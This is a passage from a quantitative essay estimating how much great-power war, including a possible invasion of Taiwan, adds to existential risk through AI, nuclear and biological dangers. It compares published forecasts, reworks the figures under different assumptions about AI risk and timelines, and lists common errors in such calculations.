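Vasco Grilo estimates the yearly chance that war causes extinction at about 1 in 16 trillion, and by that estimate these sums would be far too high. But his estimate depends almost entirely on which curve he fits to past war deaths. When he used a power law, as Clare had, he got 0.0122% a year, nearly the same as Clare's 0.0124%. A more flexible curve, which can fall faster for the deadliest wars, gave exactly zero.

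Grilo objects to the power law because it allows a war to kill more people than are alive. The deaths in the data are also far below extinction level. Between 1816 and 2014, combatant deaths in a single year never exceeded 0.15% of the world's population.

Clare replied that his estimate was probably too high but that Grilo had overcorrected. He argued that globalisation and new weapons such as machine guns and bombs had made a war as large as the Second World War possible, so wars before 1900 do not show how large a modern one could get. He thinks the possible size of wars has changed again since then. He also distrusted a starting estimate so low that hardly any evidence could shift it. To get from Grilo's figure to a tenth of Clare's, new evidence would have to raise the probability by a factor of about 200 million.

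Grilo offers his earlier figure only as a starting point, and has since estimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war specifically at 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. That is nearly 9,000 times higher than the earlier figure, but the risk over a century is still only about 1 in 18 million.

Grilo's best argument against Clare's yearly figure holds whichever curve is chosen. For the figure to be right, a war that killed a tenth of humanity in one year would need roughly a 15% chance of going on to kill everyone. Grilo found this far too high. Clare thought it high but not ludicrous, and accepted that his estimate of the risk by 2100 might be about ten times too large, which would lower it from about 1% to 0.1%.

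The statistician Aaron Clauset, who has long studied the sizes of wars, advised Grilo that nobody should trust such calculations at the extreme. An estimator who can't choose between Grilo's and Clare's estimates could take a weighted average. Giving Grilo's estimate 90% of the weight and Clare's reduced figure 10% gives 0.01% by 2100, almost all of it from Clare's figure. Someone would need to be well over 99% confident in Grilo's approach to treat direct extinction through war as negligible. Grilo's data also include only deaths in war, so they cannot be used to rule out a pandemic that starts in a weapons laboratory in peacetime.

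### The range without AI risk

The low column of the next table takes the 80,000 Hours sum without AI and doubles it, as that organisation does, to allow for lasting damage short of extinction. The middle column divides up the 0.67 percentage points left for dangers other than AI under the simplest split of Ord's estimate. It gives nuclear weapons and pandemics a tenth of Ord's figure for each, and "everything else" the rest. The high column uses all of Ord's nuclear risk, the last row of the pandemic table, and a tenth of his figures for unforeseen dangers and for the mixed group that includes nanotechnology. That tenth is more than the middle column's 0.33 for "everything else" because Ord's rounded figures add up to more than his total.

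| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Biological weapons | 0.005 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| War's contribution, in percentage points | 0.04 | 0.67 | 1.6 |

Someone who largely shares Grilo's view would give an estimate below the low column. The high column nearly equals Ord's estimate for war, which includes AI, so anyone who accepts both would have to believe that war adds almost nothing to AI risk. Most of the gap between the two columns comes from pandemics and unforeseen dangers. Better research on nuclear winter would therefore narrow the range very little.

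These figures also assume that AI does not make other weapons more dangerous. 80,000 Hours warns that AI could speed up the development of dangerous technologies, and even a system fully under human control could help its owner design a pathogen. The effect on war's contribution depends on who gets this help. If states account for 1 percentage point of Ord's 3.33% and terrorist groups for the rest, a secure peace that removed half of the states' share would lower the total by 0.5 points.

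| | Risk from engineered pandemics | War's contribution through them |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 3.3% | 0.5 points |
| AI doubles the risk from groups | 5.7% | 0.5 points |
| AI doubles the risk from states | 4.3% | 1.0 points |

AI could also lower all of these numbers, for example by helping scientists detect outbreaks and develop vaccines sooner. But AI may affect weapons well before it becomes transformative, since designing a pathogen probably requires much less capability than automating most research. A person who expects transformative AI in 2090 may therefore need to account for AI in the biological figures starting decades before then.

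## Combining the parts under different AI assumptions

McGuire and Ottinger published every number behind their forecast for Taiwan, so anyone can rerun it with a different estimate of AI risk. The forecast covers one possible war and counts catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100.

### The Taiwan calculation

For nuclear war, they multiply the chance of an invasion, the chance that the United States intervenes and the chance that the fighting turns nuclear:

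37% × 50% × 5% = 0.9%

The 37% comes from about 800 forecasters and covers the next ten years. McGuire's own figure is 25%. The 50% is also McGuire's, a little below the forecasters' 62%. The 5% is a guess, based mostly on the danger of accidents and uncontrolled escalation. For example, an American strike on Chinese anti-ship missiles might also destroy nuclear-armed ones, and China could take this for the start of an attack on its whole arsenal.

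For AI and biological risks, the estimate starts from a 7% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 3% chance of a biological one, both averages of expert and superforecaster forecasts from the 2022 tournament. It then assumes that people could prevent 40% of this combined risk, that 75% of the preventable part requires international coordination, and that 65% of that depends on the United States and China working together. It also assumes that an invasion would destroy a third of this cooperation.

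10% × 40% × 75% × 65% × 33% = 0.64%

McGuire and Ottinger say they made up the numbers in this second chain to show how such a forecast could work. Adding the two results gives their total of about 1.5 percentage points.

The two results should not be added directly, because only the nuclear figure includes the chance of an invasion. The 33% assumes that an invasion has happened. A footnote explains that it represents 25 years without cooperation out of the 75 years to 2100. Multiplying 0.64% by the 37% chance of invasion reduces it to 0.24% and the total to about 1.2 points.

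### Changing only the AI risk

In the next table, only the AI risk changes. Superforecasters put it at about 2% and experts at 12%. The 50% figure is a test value for someone much more worried.

| AI risk | AI's share, as published | AI's share, corrected | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 5% | 1.0 points |
| 7% | 29% | 14% | 1.2 points |
| 12% | 41% | 22% | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 74% | 54% | 2.2 points |

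On these assumptions, an invasion of Taiwan would add to existential risk mostly through nuclear war, unless AI risk is far higher than even the experts thought. The two groups' past accuracy does not help much in choosing between their estimates of 2% and 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

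AI's share is just as sensitive to the guessed probability of nuclear escalation. McGuire and Ottinger cite forecasts of about 1% for a conflict between India and Pakistan turning nuclear and 6.7% for a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. Replacing their 5% with 1% raises AI's corrected share from 14% to 39%, while replacing it with 6.7% lowers the share to 11%. Better evidence on nuclear escalation would therefore help as much as better evidence on AI in judging whether this war adds to existential risk mostly through AI.

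The 33% figure also depends on an unstated assumption about AI timelines. Losing 25 of 75 years of cooperation removes a third of the benefit only if the risk is the same in every year until 2100. If the whole 7% risk instead comes in the year transformative AI arrives, an invasion makes a difference only if it has already happened by then and cooperation has not yet resumed.

| When the AI risk comes | AI's part of the estimate |
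|---|---|
| Evenly until 2100 | 0.17 points |
| All in 2030 | 0.28 points |
| All in 2040 | 0.51 points |
| All in 2070 | 0 |

The figure is lower for 2030 than for 2040 because only about half of the possible invasions would have happened by 2030. By 2070, cooperation would have resumed even after an invasion in 2035. Changing the timeline while keeping AI equally dangerous can therefore triple AI's part of the estimate or remove it.

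### From catastrophe to extinction

Most people who ask about war's contribution to existential risk care about a worse outcome than the death of a tenth of humanity. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same forecasters about deaths on that scale and about extinction, so their answers can be used to convert an estimate of one risk into an estimate of the other.

| | Kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Causes extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophes |
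|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| AI: superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI: experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. Their estimates differed much more for nuclear extinction than for nuclear catastrophe. The institute suggests they may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear war.

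Applying these shares to the corrected Taiwan estimate, and leaving out biological weapons for simplicity, gives the following:

| | Nuclear part | AI part | AI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of over 10% of humanity | 0.93 points | 0.17 points | 15% |
| Extinction, with superforecasters' shares | 0.017 points | 0.030 points | 63% |
| Extinction, with experts' shares | 0.064 points | 0.042 points | 40% |

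The nuclear part shrinks by a factor of 15 to 54, while the AI part shrinks by a factor of only four to six. AI's share can therefore rise from 15% to 63% even if an analyst's view of how dangerous AI is stays the same.

Extinction is still narrower than existential catastrophe. If every AI catastrophe in the estimate were also existential, the AI part would stay at 0.17 points and its share would be 72% or 91%, depending on which group's nuclear figures one uses.

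Ord's figures would raise the share further. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that superforecasters put extinction risk from nuclear war at about a fifth of that from AI, while Ord puts existential risk from nuclear war at a hundredth of that from AI. The ratios differ mainly because Ord thinks AI is much more dangerous than the superforecasters do. His 2% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's potential is almost the same as their 1.9%.

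### What a war adds at different levels of AI risk

McGuire and Ottinger's method makes war's effect proportional to AI risk, as does the simple formula that attributes a tenth of every risk to war. This works for low risks, but for high ones the result can exceed 100%. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of which future events would change people's minds about AI, multiplied an average AI risk of 17% by a factor for each event. Doubling 17% gives 34%, but doubling 60% would give 120%.

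Working with odds avoids the problem. The odds of a catastrophe are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 10% risk means odds of 10 to 90. If war doubles them to 20 to 90, the new risk is 20 ÷ 110, or about 18%.

| AI risk without a war | AI risk after a war that doubles the odds | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1 point |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 17 points |
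| 90% | 94.7% | 5 points |

War adds the most to existential risk when AI risk is about 41%. It adds less at lower levels because carelessness has less risk to magnify, and less at higher levels because the probability of disaster has less room to rise. Someone who is nearly certain that AI is safe, or that it will end in disaster, should therefore expect war to make little difference to the outcome.

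#### Evidence on the size of the effect

Doubling is an assumption, but one set of forecasts comes close to it. In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. One question concerned a declared war lasting at least a year between two or more of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia. These are the median answers:

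| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a war by 2030 | 11.5% | 2% |
| AI risk by 2100 if it happens | 40% | 0.20% |
| AI risk by 2100 if it does not | 18.9% | 0.12% |
| Increase in the odds | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |

Multiplying the chance of war by the rise in AI risk that a war would cause gives about 2.4 percentage points for the worried group, roughly 1,500 times the sceptics' 0.0016. The groups are fairly close on how much a war would multiply the odds of an AI catastrophe, and nearly all of the disagreement comes from how dangerous they think AI is to begin with.

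These answers are rough, because participants spent no more than ten minutes on the question and the researchers calculated the risk without a war from the other answers. One check is to average the risks with and without a war, weighted by the chance of war. For the worried group this gives about 21%, in line with the 20% to 25% they gave for AI risk overall. The answers to a question about armed conflict between China and Taiwan fail the same check. The worried group's medians were 22% with a conflict and 10% without one, and their weighted average is only 14%, so those figures are a poor basis for an estimate.

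A more serious problem is that the forecasts may not describe what a war would cause. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered everything that a war would reveal about the world in 2030, including how AI had developed. Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that war has no effect on AI risk at all:

| | Chance of war | AI risk, with or without a war |
|---|---|---|
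| Fast progress | 20% | 30% |
| Slow progress | 4% | 5% |

Most wars in this example happen when progress is fast. The average AI risk is therefore 26% in futures with a war and 16% in futures without one, so the odds are 1.8 times as high after a war even though war has no effect on the risk. Some of the increase in the forecasts probably arises this way. Doubling the odds is then a reasonable middle value for a severe war, but no one has ruled out a much smaller effect.

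#### Which risk to put into the table

The effect is not proportional, so the result depends on which AI risk it is applied to. In Ord's calculation (50% × 20% = 10%), a careless government can affect only the 20% chance of losing control. Doubling the odds of that raises it from 20% to 33%, which raises the overall risk from 10% to 16.7%, an increase of 6.7 points. Doubling the odds of the overall 10% directly would add about 8 points.

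Averaging different people's estimates before applying the effect of war can cause a larger error. If one expert says 1% and another says 90%, applying the effect to their average of 45.5% adds 17 percentage points. Applying it to each estimate and then averaging the results adds about 3 points. The order hardly matters for the 2% and 12% that McGuire and Ottinger average.

### A grid of AI risk and arrival date

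A war adds this risk only if it happens before AI arrives and recently enough to matter. The grid shows the added risk multiplied by the chance of such a war, in percentage points. At the constant yearly rate used earlier, that chance is 1.5% if AI is one year away, 6% if it is four years away and 14% if it is 14 or 34 years away. AI risk here means the risk in a secure peace, given that AI arrives on the date shown.

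| AI risk in a secure peace | AI in 1 year | AI in 4 years | AI in 14 or 34 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

The highest values are in the row for 50%, and later dates matter more than earlier ones. But these figures leave out futures in which states fear a war that never comes. If this fear raises the odds of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, an AI risk of 10% rises by 0.9 percentage points in every future without a war.

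| AI risk of 10% in a secure peace | AI in 1 year | AI in 4 years | AI in 14 or 34 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| War before AI | 0.12 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| Fear of war, without a war | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.91 |

Fear accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total if AI is a year away, and for less than half if it is 14 years away. A person with a short timeline who wants to improve the estimate should therefore study how rivalry affects AI companies now, while a person with a long timeline has more reason to study what a war would do. Adding the same line to every row gives these totals:

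| AI risk in a secure peace | AI in 1 year | AI in 4 years | AI in 14 or 34 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.91 |
| 50% | 2.60 | 3.24 | 4.38 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.37 |

In most rows, the total roughly doubles from the earliest date to the latest. It is about nine times as large at an AI risk of 10% as at 1%. Timelines matter, but for a reader with time to estimate only one input, it is more useful to estimate the AI risk.

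A forecaster who is unsure of the date can weight the columns. With a 60% chance that AI is one year away and a 40% chance that it is 14 or 34 years away, an AI risk of 10% gives

(60% × 1.00) + (40% × 1.91) = about 1.4 points

Forecasters who expect AI soon may also think it more dangerous, because there is less time to prepare. If so, they should use a row with a higher AI risk for the early dates than for the late ones.

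### When war delays AI

The grid changes if a war delays AI long enough to make it safer. A two-year delay that lowers AI risk from 10% to 8%, as in the optimistic case for a chip shortage, multiplies the odds by about 0.8. If the same war also doubled the odds by making developers careless, the two effects together would multiply them by about 1.6. War would still add risk, but the increase in the odds would be about 40% smaller than without the delay.

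The 2023 forecasts suggest that slowing AI could do more than this. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how high AI risk would be if yearly corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or less by 2030. The worried group's median was 10% in that case and 26% otherwise, a fall of about two-thirds in the odds. However, investment might also fall because AI had proved disappointing, and disappointing AI would be less dangerous anyway. A war that destroyed chip plants would not make the technology less promising, so it might reduce the risk by less than these forecasts imply.

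Suppose, to be generous to the case for delay, that a war halves the odds of an AI catastrophe overall, even after allowing for wartime carelessness. In futures without a war, fear of war still raises those odds by a tenth.

| AI risk in a secure peace | AI in 1 year | AI in 4 years | AI in 14 or 34 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| 10% | +0.81 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| 50% | +2.10 | +1.24 | −0.29 |
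| 90% | +0.69 | +0.28 | −0.44 |

Even on this assumption, ruling out great-power war would lower AI risk in ten of the twelve cases, because it would also remove the fear of war. In the other two, AI risk is high and AI arrives late, so a war has had time to happen and the delay helps most. The one-year column probably still overstates how much war helps, since the chips needed for AI that arrives in 2027 may already be running.

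### Adding the other dangers

The figures so far cover only AI risk up until AI arrives. A complete estimate must also include war's contribution through other dangers, which ranged from 0.04 to 1.6 percentage points, with a middle value of 0.67. It needs a separate line for wars that AI causes and wars fought after AI arrives.

For AI in four years, with war doubling the odds, AI's share of the total is as follows:

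| AI risk in a secure peace | Other dangers low (0.04) | Other dangers middle (0.67) | Other dangers high (1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 19% | 9% |
| 10% | 97% | 66% | 45% |
| 50% | 99% | 83% | 67% |

Each column supports the usual claim that war matters mostly through AI when AI is dangerous. But people who disagree about AI risk usually belong in different columns as well as different rows. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear catastrophes. A general optimist might belong in the top left corner and a general pessimist in the bottom right.

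For the optimist, war adds 0.19 points of risk, and 79% of that comes through AI. For the pessimist, war adds 4.8 points, 25 times as much, but a smaller share (67%) comes through AI. Changing only the AI risk helps show how an estimate works, but it exaggerates how much AI's share differs between real people.

The total also needs to be checked against an estimate made by another method. McGuire and Ottinger compared their 0.9% for nuclear war over Taiwan with the 4% to 8% that forecasters gave for all nuclear catastrophes by 2100. That one possible war would account for 12% to 23% of the total, which they found believable. They also warned that lists of detailed scenarios tend to grow. Someone who would give 2% to a nuclear catastrophe between the United States and China might list Taiwan, accidents, the South China Sea, Korea and a few others, and get a total above 2%.

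### Checking for errors

Five mistakes are especially common in sums of this kind, and each leaves a sign that a reader can look for.

1. **Mismatched horizons.** The sign is a set of probabilities that end in different years. McGuire and Ottinger's 37% covers invasions in the next ten years, while their AI risk runs to 2100, so the estimate leaves out later invasions. To test for this, end every line in the same year. Superforecasters put 46% of the century's nuclear catastrophe risk before 2050 but only 34% of the AI risk. Comparing AI risk to 2050 with nuclear risk to 2100 would therefore make AI look about a third as important as it should.

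2. **Mixed outcomes.** The sign is one line that exceeds someone else's total for the same danger. McGuire and Ottinger's 0.9% for a nuclear war over Taiwan is nine times Ord's figure for all nuclear war, because he counts only existential catastrophes. A subtler version treats any use of nuclear weapons as a catastrophe. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, but only 0.5% that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by then. McGuire and Ottinger avoid the problem only by assuming that a nuclear war between the United States and China would use a large part of both arsenals.

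3. **Direct and indirect effects confused.** Double the AI risk and see whether the AI line moves. A line for rushed development or lost cooperation should nearly double when the risk is low. If it stays where it was, it probably covers only direct harm from AI weapons in the fighting, like the 0.005% in the 80,000 Hours sum.

4. **AI counted twice.** The sign is a final AI risk higher than the one the analyst believes in. Ord's 10% describes the world as it is, with its rivalries and possible wars. Using it as the risk in a secure peace, with AI four years away, adds 1.33 points and implies that today's risk is 11.3%. Starting from 8.8% gives a present risk of 10% and a contribution from war of about 1.2 points.

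5. **War treated as independent of AI progress.** Here the sign is a chance of war that stays the same however fast AI improves, as it does in the grid. In the example with fast and slow progress, the average chance of war is 12%. If war doubles the odds of an AI catastrophe, multiplying that 12% by the average effect gives 1.2 points. Working out each future separately gives 1.7, because war is most likely exactly when AI is most dangerous.
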